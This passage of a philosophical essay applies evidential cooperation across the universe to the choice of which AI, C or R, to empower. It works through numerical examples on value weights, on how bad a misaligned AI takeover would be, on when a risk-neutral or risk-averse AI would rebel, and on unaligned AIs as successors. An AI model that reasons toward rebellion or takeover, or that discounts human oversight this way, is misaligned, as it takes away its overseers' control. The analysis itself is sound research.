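She should choose the policy that gives everything to the majority if she is 90% confident that her values are the common ones, and equal weights if she thinks the chances are even. Her best choice changes at two-thirds confidence, where all three forms of cooperation give her an expected 100 units. The 80% policy is never strictly the best choice in advance, but it is the only one in the table that both groups would still prefer to acting alone once they knew whose values were common.

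The strongest argument for letting common values win outright is that agents who take their own existence as evidence that they are typical might all agree to favour the majority before knowing how common their values are, and on average they would be right to do so. But Gloor's objections to fixing weights in advance apply here too. The losers may not keep the agreement, and most people can already guess whether they are in the majority.

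### Weaker correlation and diminishing returns

So far, each agent's decision has been equally good evidence about both groups. Suppose instead that an agent has only 80% as much influence over the other group as over her own. If C's holders hand over *k* of their opportunities that suit R, they lose *k* units of C, and R's holders produce 10 units of C in return. C's holders gain if 10 × 0.8 is greater than *k*, so *k* must be less than 8. R's holders give up 5 units and receive 2*k*, so they gain if 2*k* × 0.8 is greater than 5, so *k* must be more than about 3.1. With equal influence, *k* could be anywhere between 2.5 and 10.

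At 50%, the only remaining possibility is *k* = 5, where neither side gains anything, and below 50% there is no deal. In Finnveden's example about suffering, by contrast, halving the correlation only halved the advantage of the more common concern. The results differ because his reader values both kinds of work herself, whereas C's holders value R only for what they can get in return.

The example also exaggerates the danger of weighting by numbers. It contains only two kinds of opportunity, so a small change in the weights can leave one side with nothing. Treutlein analyses a smoother case, in which three-quarters of agents are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. Each agent can divide its resources between the two values, and the benefit it produces for each value grows with the square root of the resources it invests in that value. If all agents promote only their own values,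 the common value gets 0.75 and the rare one 0.25. Under his version of the Nash solution, they get about 0.92 and 0.39.

The next table applies different weights to his model.

| Weight of common value to rare value | Common value gets | Rare value gets |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| About 2.4 to 1 (Treutlein's Nash solution) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 to 1 (in proportion to numbers) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
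| 9 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Any ratio of weights between about 1.1 and 3.9 benefits both sides, and if the weights are proportional to each side's numbers, each gains about 26%. If the population were divided 90 to 10 instead, weights of 9 to 1 would still benefit both, by about 10% each. The same weights left R with nothing in the earlier example, but here the first few resources that an agent spends on the rare value do a lot of good and take very little from the common value, so even a low weight justifies some help.

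Sometimes only one side's returns diminish. In another of Treutlein's examples, adapted from one of Armstrong's, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two of them spend on her values. Each person's spending on Bob's values gives him utility equal to the square root of twice the amount, and the two results are added together. If they each promote their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each of them instead spends 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both are better off, even though Bob spends 3 of his 5 units on the values of someone with twice his resources.

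Diminishing returns therefore make it easier to favour the common value without driving away the holders of the rare one. They don't help if the rare value comes in large indivisible units, such as an enormous monument that is worthless until finished.

### Values that are already well supplied

Returns can also diminish across the whole universe, and this can count against common values because many agents may already be promoting them. This makes no difference to a total utilitarian, but some agents may value the first thousand libraries of mathematics far more than the next thousand, wherever the libraries are.

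Such values don't add up across places, so Treutlein leaves them out of most of his analysis. We can still see their effect roughly by returning to the ninety and ten agents, who produced 135 units of C and 15 of R on their own. The table assumes that both groups' utilities grow in the same way and that their units are comparable.

| How the value of the total grows | Worth of an extra unit of R to its holders, compared with an extra unit of C to C's | After weighting by the number of holders |
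|---|---|---|
| In proportion | The same | C counts 9 times as much |
| With its square root | 3 times as much | C counts 3 times as much |
| With its logarithm | 9 times as much | They count equally |
| Not at all above 100 units | C's holders gain nothing | Only R counts |

If returns are logarithmic, C's holders already have more of what they want, but their larger number exactly offsets this. If they already have everything they want, helping them is pointless, no matter how many of them there are.

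Two of Oesterheld's other rules of thumb also favour rare values in some cases. He suggests giving extra attention to a value system when a rare opportunity to do a lot for it arises, since its holders would otherwise have little reason to cooperate. He also recommends that each decision favour the prominent value systems with the most at stake. If our chooser could produce either 1 unit of C or 30 units of R, she should promote R even if C has nine times the weight of R.

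Other people's efforts on Earth also matter. Finnveden suggests dividing effort between creating good futures and preventing bad ones according to how many people hold each set of values and are sympathetic to ECL. He then suggests giving more to any set that is underrepresented among such people on Earth compared with the universe at large. Gloor similarly proposes correcting for historical accidents, such as who happened to found a movement.

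Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sympathetic people hold one set of values and 200 hold another, but the two are equally common among cooperators elsewhere. If everyone has the same resources and opportunities, the first group should spend three-eighths of its effort on the second group's values, so that each set gets half of the total. This would be hard to do in practice because we know the proportions on Earth only roughly and those elsewhere hardly at all. Still, a value can deserve extra help here because it is common in the universe but rare on Earth.

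## Which AIs to empower

So far C and R have differed mainly in how many agents hold their goals. Two real AIs would also differ in other ways, some of which could matter more to our chooser than how common their goals are.

### What to find out about C and R

She should first check that each AI's goal is universe-wide. Suppose R wants green triangles only in its own galaxy. Agents elsewhere who want triangles only in their own galaxies would then gain nothing if she empowered R, however many of them there are.

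A small overlap with her own values can outweigh a large difference in how common two sets of values are. Suppose a benefit to her own values counts as 1, and cooperation alone gives C's values a weight of 0.04 and R's a weight of 0.02, the same 2 to 1 ratio as in the example with ninety and ten holders. If she then discovers that she cares about R's goal 3% as much as her own and about C's not at all, the weights become about 0.05 for R and 0.04 for C.

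It also matters how the AI would treat other value systems. Suppose each AI would control a galaxy that can produce 100 units of its goal. A cooperative AI might spend a tenth of the galaxy on projects that give other value systems five times what it gives up. A spiteful one might use the same tenth to do equally large damage. If she gives those other values an average weight of 0.1, because she partly shares some of them, the galaxy is worth this much to her:

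| What the AI does | C | R |
|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on its own goal | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Spends a tenth helping others | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Spends a tenth harming others | −1.4 | −3.2 |

With these invented numbers, a cooperative R beats an uncooperative C if she gives the other values a weight above about 0.044.

Finally, she needs to know who would get the galaxy otherwise. It would be worth 100 if people who share her values controlled it, so raising their chance of getting it by two percentage points is worth about as much as replacing an uncooperative R with an uncooperative C. If she could do either, it would make little sense to spend years finding out which goal is more popular among aliens.

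### Struggles between universe-wide values

People on Earth also compete over whose values will shape the future, and Finnveden thinks ECL should make them care somewhat less about who wins. He imagines a supporter of faction A, which is competing for influence with faction B, where both factions have universe-wide values. She can work on winning that competition, in which A gains only what B loses, or on something both factions want, such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

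If supporters of B can also reason well about decisions, some distant planet probably has supporters of B in the mirror-image position. When a supporter of A chooses the common good here, A loses a little influence here. But her choice is evidence that those distant supporters of B will also choose the common good, which would give A a little more influence there.

How far she should go depends on the ratio between her influence over supporters of B and her influence over other supporters of A. Suppose there are equally many of each. One unit of effort in the struggle moves one unit of influence from one faction to the other, and the same effort spent on the common good is worth *g* to both. Each supporter of A who switches costs A's values 1 − *g*. Each supporter of B who switches stops taking a unit from A and adds *g*, so A's values gain 1 + *g*. If *r* is the ratio of her influence over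 B's supporters to her influence over A's, she should switch when

g > (1 − r) / (1 + r)

| r | How much the common good must be worth, compared with a unit of influence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 |

At one-third, the guess for distant civilisations, she should switch to a common project even if it is worth only slightly more than half as much to her as the influence she could have won. At 10%, she should switch only if the project is worth almost as much to her as that influence.

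Finnveden also points out that a faction with universe-wide values may itself come to accept ECL if it stays in power long enough. It would then help other value systems, including A's, wherever there were gains from trade.

He doesn't think this changes much in practice, because competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is not really a conflict between universe-wide value systems. He judges such contests by who is more likely to cause a catastrophe along the way, and who is more likely to build a society with reasonably impartial values and the philosophical skill to work out the best version of them. The argument matters more to someone determined to spread one doctrine, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, or to gain power personally for impartial ends.

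The argument is also weaker for C and R than for human factions. When people on Earth hold a value, we know that minds very similar to ours can come to care deeply about it, which makes correlated decisions more likely. We can also promote that value without much guesswork by supporting the people who hold it and taking their advice, whereas nobody can advise our chooser on behalf of the distant holders of C's values.

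### How bad a takeover would be

If the values of distant AIs deserve some weight, a misaligned AI seizing control of our future is less bad, because it would achieve something that AIs elsewhere want. Finnveden accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He thinks a random AI's values probably deserve at most half the weight of one's own, in which case a takeover would still be at least half as bad as it seemed. ECL is therefore unlikely to reduce the value of work on preventing misalignment by more than half.

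Half is the maximum weight, and the realistic figure is probably much lower. Our decisions may not correlate with those of AIs at all, and the AIs we build may have neither universe-wide values nor any interest in ECL. If three in ten possible misaligned AIs had both and deserved the full half weight, and the rest deserved none, we would still lose 85% of the value of the future in a takeover.

Any change in priorities also depends on what else she could work on. For people concerned with the very long-term future, the obvious alternative is preventing human extinction from other causes, such as pandemics. But ECL lowers that priority too, because if humans die out, alien civilisations will eventually take some of the space we would have colonised, and their values may deserve weight.

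Finnveden roughly estimates that if humanity died out, only about a tenth of the space we could have reached before anyone else would go unused. Perhaps a third of that space is beyond anyone else's reach, and he supposes there is a one-third chance that intelligence wouldn't evolve again on Earth. Even someone who cared as much about alien values as about her own would therefore lose about a tenth of the value if humanity died out.

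The table uses his estimate and counts any new intelligent species on Earth as aliens. It also assumes that twice as much space is twice as good, which holds for some universe-wide values but not for most people's values as a whole.

| Weight on alien values | Weight on the AI's values | Loss from extinction | Loss from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.18 | 0.05 | 84% | 95% |
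| 0.45 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0% |

In the second and third rows, where alien values get more weight than the AI's, the losses from takeover and extinction both shrink, but the loss from extinction shrinks more. Since aliens probably correlate with us better than AIs do, taking ECL seriously could make preventing takeover a *higher* priority relative to preventing other kinds of extinction.

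This allows an unusual trade. Finnveden describes a civilisation that shifts its efforts so that its risk of an AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points while its risk of dying out from other causes rises by 0.1001. Its total risk rises very slightly, but if a disaster happens, its neighbours are more likely to find empty space instead of a hostile AI. If many civilisations did this, each might gain more from its neighbours' shifts than it lost from its own.

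An AI that accepted ECL might also treat humans better after taking over. It could leave us a single solar system, a negligible sacrifice for an AI with a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. But it would have a reason to do so only if distant agents cared specifically about preserving young civilisations like ours, and preferred this to whatever else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

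### Changing what a misaligned AI wants

If the chooser can't prevent a takeover, she might still influence what the AI wants. Finnveden considers building AIs so that, if they end up misaligned, they pursue goals that distant misaligned AIs would endorse. If our decisions are evidence about those distant AIs, they might do something for our values in return. This would favour changing an AI with rare values into one with common values, but he warns that it is very difficult to tell which changes would be good or bad.

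Bostrom suggested a "Hail Mary" approach that doesn't require guessing what distant AIs want. The programmers give an AI the goal of following the lead of other hypothetical AIs that might exist in the multiverse. He proposed this as a fallback for when an attempt to give an AI complicated human values would probably fail, in the hope that some of those other AIs have values close enough to ours for the result to be acceptable. The problem for our chooser is that the AI might follow whichever AIs were most numerous or powerful, including those that would never do anything for her.

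A change to an AI can also help in one respect and do harm in another. For example, making its values only partly like ours could lead it to want minds to exist without understanding what is good for them, and it could then fill a galaxy with suffering. An AI that filled the galaxy with green triangles would waste it, but might not cause any suffering there, unless the most efficient way to make triangles was to build workers that can suffer.

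It is also unclear whether to give an AI universe-wide values. Only an AI with such values has a reason to take part in ECL, but an AI that cares about everything everywhere may be harder to live alongside. The philosopher William MacAskill, interviewed by Wiblin about the character of AIs, argues for making AIs averse to risk. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so it would make a deal with us instead of rebelling.

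Suppose that 10²⁰ units of resources are at stake and we offer an AI 1% of them. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it will prefer to rebel whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it values them by their logarithm, the offer gives it 18/20, or 90%, of the satisfaction of having everything. It will then rebel only if its chance of success is above 90%. (We assume that a failed rebellion leaves it with a single unit, which is worth nothing on this scale.)

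Suppose instead that the AI cares about the logarithm of the total amount in the *whole universe*, and that distant agents already devote a thousand times as much to its goal as is at stake here. Anything it can win here would add so little to that total that its value to the AI is almost exactly proportional to its size. The AI is once again willing to rebel whenever its chance of success is above about 1%. So an AI that is safely cautious when it cares only about its own galaxy could become reckless if it cares about the whole universe.

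One way around this is for an AI to want every galaxy to have *some* triangles, with each additional triangle in the same galaxy mattering less than the last. It would then care about the whole universe but still be cautious about its own galaxy. It would also make a good partner for other value systems, since gains from compromise in Treutlein's model are largest when returns diminish quickly. But nobody knows how to train an AI to have such a precise attitude, and a small error could produce the reckless version.

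Finally, helping distant AIs could work against our chooser even if those AIs are willing to cooperate. They might get most of what they want by cooperating with one another and have little to gain from cooperating with her, just as Ann and Ben had little to gain from cooperating with Kim. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, this may be usual.

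### Traits that most value systems would welcome

Our chooser can do something that many agents would appreciate without knowing which goals are popular. Finnveden guesses that aliens probably prefer more space to less, and probably prefer dealing with cooperative agents to dealing with ones prone to conflict. We can expect an agent that loves mathematics and an agent that loves triangles to both have these preferences.

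Finnveden's candidates for good traits follow from the second guess. They include a lack of spite, a willingness to compromise, and Bostrom's idea of value porosity, which roughly means giving an AI values that make it easy for other agents to influence it or trade with it. An AI with these traits might treat aliens better if it met them in space, and it might do more for agents it never met but whose existence it could infer.

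Changing these traits has an important advantage over changing a particular goal. If our chooser turns R into C but has misjudged how common C's values are, she has done nothing for the agents she hoped to help. Removing an AI's spite benefits agents with nearly any values, whichever values turn out to be common. The benefit also depends much less on whether the agents elsewhere are evolved creatures or AIs.

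But the traits need careful definition. An AI that always compromises may give in to threats, which gives other agents more reason to threaten it. Suppose an aggressor can spend 1 unit to threaten damage worth 10. If the AI pays 5 to avoid the damage, the aggressor gains 4, whereas it would lose 1 by threatening an AI known never to pay. A sensible version of the trait would make the AI willing to share the gains from mutually beneficial deals but unwilling to pay anyone to refrain from harm. Such deals and payments can be hard to tell apart when the parties disagree about what would have happened without a deal.

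Skill in decision theory can also both help and harm. An agent that bargains badly might rush to make a binding demand before anyone else does, which theorists call a commitment race. If two agents each commit to taking 80% of the same resources, neither can back down and both may end up with nothing. Finnveden suggests that knowing about ECL could discourage such premature commitments, because they are so uncooperative. But he also thinks it may be wise to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. An AI that learned too much about distant civilisations too early could lose its reason to cooperate with them, like the player who heard from the postal worker.

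Finnveden therefore pays particular attention to decisions an AI might make soon after gaining power. We are more likely to affect those than decisions it makes a million years later, when any trace of its original training may have disappeared. He would mostly leave humanity's own far-future decisions to our successors, who will know far more about which other values exist. We can help them most by making sure they are competent and philosophically careful, which would be a good idea even without ECL.

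*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* partly explains why an AI might pick up cooperative traits from its training even if it failed to pick up the values its developers intended. Some properties that lead to morally good results might be about as easy to train as obedience, or even easier. Developers could try to instil several desirable features at once, including obedience, and hope that at least one sticks. One reason the paper gives for doing so is that an AI from Earth might become a nicer "acausal citizen", meaning a better neighbour to agents it can affect only through correlated decisions.

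Training AIs to be cooperative in case they turn out disobedient works better if the two kinds of training fail independently. Suppose that training fails to make an AI obedient 30% of the time, and fails to make it cooperative equally often. If the failures are independent, 70% of disobedient AIs will still be cooperative, but if the same flaw causes both, none of them will be. Teaching cooperation by a different method from obedience, or at a different stage of training, might make the failures less likely to coincide.

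Any extra effort must also interfere very little with alignment. In the first table, an AI with R's goal is worth 2.0 to our chooser if it doesn't cooperate and 6.8 if it does, compared with 100 for people who share her values. With a 10% chance of ending up with the misaligned AI, making sure that it would cooperate is worthwhile only if this raises that chance by less than about half a percentage point. Cooperation gains her at most 4.8 if alignment fails, whereas ending up with the misaligned AI instead of people who share her values loses her more than 90.

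Developers already choose traits of this kind. In Wiblin's interview, MacAskill says he would rather give AIs prosocial drives, such as considering the consequences for other people, than have them promote one moral view. Anthropic took a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks the models to handle conflicts between value systems fairly and to act, where possible, in ways that people with very different views could accept. It also suggests considering which principles one would want a wider class of agents to follow in the same situation, which is close to the reasoning behind ECL. For now, however, it asks the models to prioritize not undermining human oversight over acting on their own ethical judgement.

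OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, relies more on an order of authority among the company, the developers who build on its models, and users. A model is supposed to help people pursue their own aims and have no agenda of its own. Both companies thus describe how an AI should behave towards others in far more detail than what it should want the universe to contain. But these documents set out what the companies intend, and a misaligned AI is by definition one that turned out differently.

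### Whether an unaligned AI could be a good successor

Some people argue that we might be happy to leave the future to AIs with values unlike ours, even without considering distant agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that it could be good for AIs to spread through the universe and achieve their goals either because they are doing what we want or because it is good for them to flourish on their own terms. In 2018 he guessed that the value of their flourishing could make up for about 25% of what we would lose by building an unaligned AI. He was very unsure, and thought that further reflection might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

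He also counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be at least 90% as valuable as an aligned AI. In our chooser's table, the best possible version of C scores 8.6 out of 100.

The most interesting candidate, which is not much like C or R, is a civilisation that evolves in a computer simulation. Christiano imagines running the simulation until it produces an intelligent civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its members the real world and letting them take over. He doesn't regard this as a realistic plan, but it applies the argument for cooperation to the choice of a successor. Some distant civilisation may be simulating creatures like us and facing the same decision. If we would hand over control, that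 is evidence that it would too.

Suppose that a civilisation has a 60% chance of keeping control of its future if it builds its own AI, and that a simulated civilisation would have a 90% chance. If every civilisation hands control to another that would have done the same for it, and each is simulated as often as it simulates others, each can expect to control 0.9 regions instead of 0.6. But a civilisation must avoid handing control to creatures who would never do this for anyone, because that rewards agents who contribute nothing. It must also avoid creatures who would hand control to anyone, because they may pass it on to such agents.

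To apply this test, we would have to predict what a whole alien civilisation would do once it had powerful AIs, without being able to simulate those AIs. Critics think this could be as difficult as alignment. Defenders reply that anyone able to rerun evolution could watch the same creatures under thousands of different conditions, and even ask some of them for help. We can't currently do this with C or R. If we know only that an AI wants mathematics, we can infer very little about whether it would have given us control of its future.

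People who find this appealing often have the golden rule in mind, and they risk counting it twice. Someone might care about strangers because she would want them to care about her, and then add weight because her choice is evidence about theirs. When asked about this, Christiano agreed that if decision theory explains the intuition, the intuition is weaker evidence that we value strangers for their own sake. In Finnveden's formula, she should lower her estimate of the overlap *f* before adding the part that comes from cooperation.

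Matthew Barnett objects to the assumption that unaligned AIs would be worth so little. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he traces it to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser and to a broader belief that AIs will have alien or "random" preferences unless we make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. He cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that this picture influences many effective altruists. A total utilitarian has no reason to care whether happy beings share human preferences, so preferring aligned AIs looks arbitrary for her unless they would create more happiness than unaligned ones.

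This is a fair challenge to a utilitarian who compares unaligned AIs with an ideal future. Most humans aren't utilitarians, and a future under human control might also contain much less happiness than it could. But an AI with goals other than happiness will create happy minds only by accident or because they are useful. A future in which nobody aims at happiness will probably contain much less of it than one in which even a few powerful people do. Some humans already aim at it, and more might after careful reflection. An AI's experiences would add some value, but its preferences are more important because they determine how it uses all the other matter it controls.

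The charge of arbitrariness is weaker against our chooser. If her values are an accident of history, so are C's and R's, so this gives her no reason to adopt theirs instead. She would give weight to an unaligned AI's goal because it overlapped with her own values, or because promoting it was a good way to cooperate. Barnett's point could still raise her estimate of the overlap, since AIs that learn from human writing may end up with preferences much closer to hers than a preference for mathematics or triangles would be.

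Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, also doubts that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to join human society and pursue their goals by seeking legal rights. If he is right, our chooser may never face an all-or-nothing decision between C and R. She might instead influence how much property each can own and which agreements each can enforce, and she could see how they treat their neighbours before giving either more power.

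The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how a more powerful party should treat agents with other values. A paperclip maximiser, nicknamed Clippy, wants to fill the universe with one carefully optimised pattern, and a total utilitarian wants much the same thing with a different pattern. Carlsmith argues that we should be nicer than Clippy, both by sparing some leftover matter and energy for agents with other values and by treating them well in general, which includes respecting their boundaries when we are strong enough to ignore them.

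Respect for boundaries is a good reason not to destroy C or R, or take what belongs to them, merely because their goals seem pointless. It is a much weaker reason to create either of them or to give them a galaxy. A person can respect her neighbour's right to decorate his garden as he likes without buying him more land. Respect for boundaries also doesn't settle what to do about an AI that tortures minds it has created inside its own territory without harming anyone outside.

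Other writers doubt that human preferences are the right standard for an AI. Dale and Saad mention sociopaths and sadists, whose preferences nobody would want a powerful AI to adopt, and propose a parliamentary approach to choosing its values. Forethought goes further and makes a case for handing control to AIs that pursue what is good, even if the result would seem alien to us. Without a handover, human values will probably still change dramatically over long periods, and the future may be far from ideal, so a handover only has to be better than that. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is also what we would want after ideal reflection.

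Forethought offers a compromise for people who find this frightening, in which current human values could govern the space around us while distant regions produced as much value as possible. This would suit people whose values are partly local and partly universe-wide, because it would mostly satisfy both. But it would not help C unless mathematical knowledge turned out to be what is good.

We also have a practical reason to delay any handover. If we build an aligned AI first, we can still decide later that an AI with other values deserves some or all of the galaxies. If we begin with C or R, we probably can't change our minds, unless the AI is cooperative enough to give the galaxies back.
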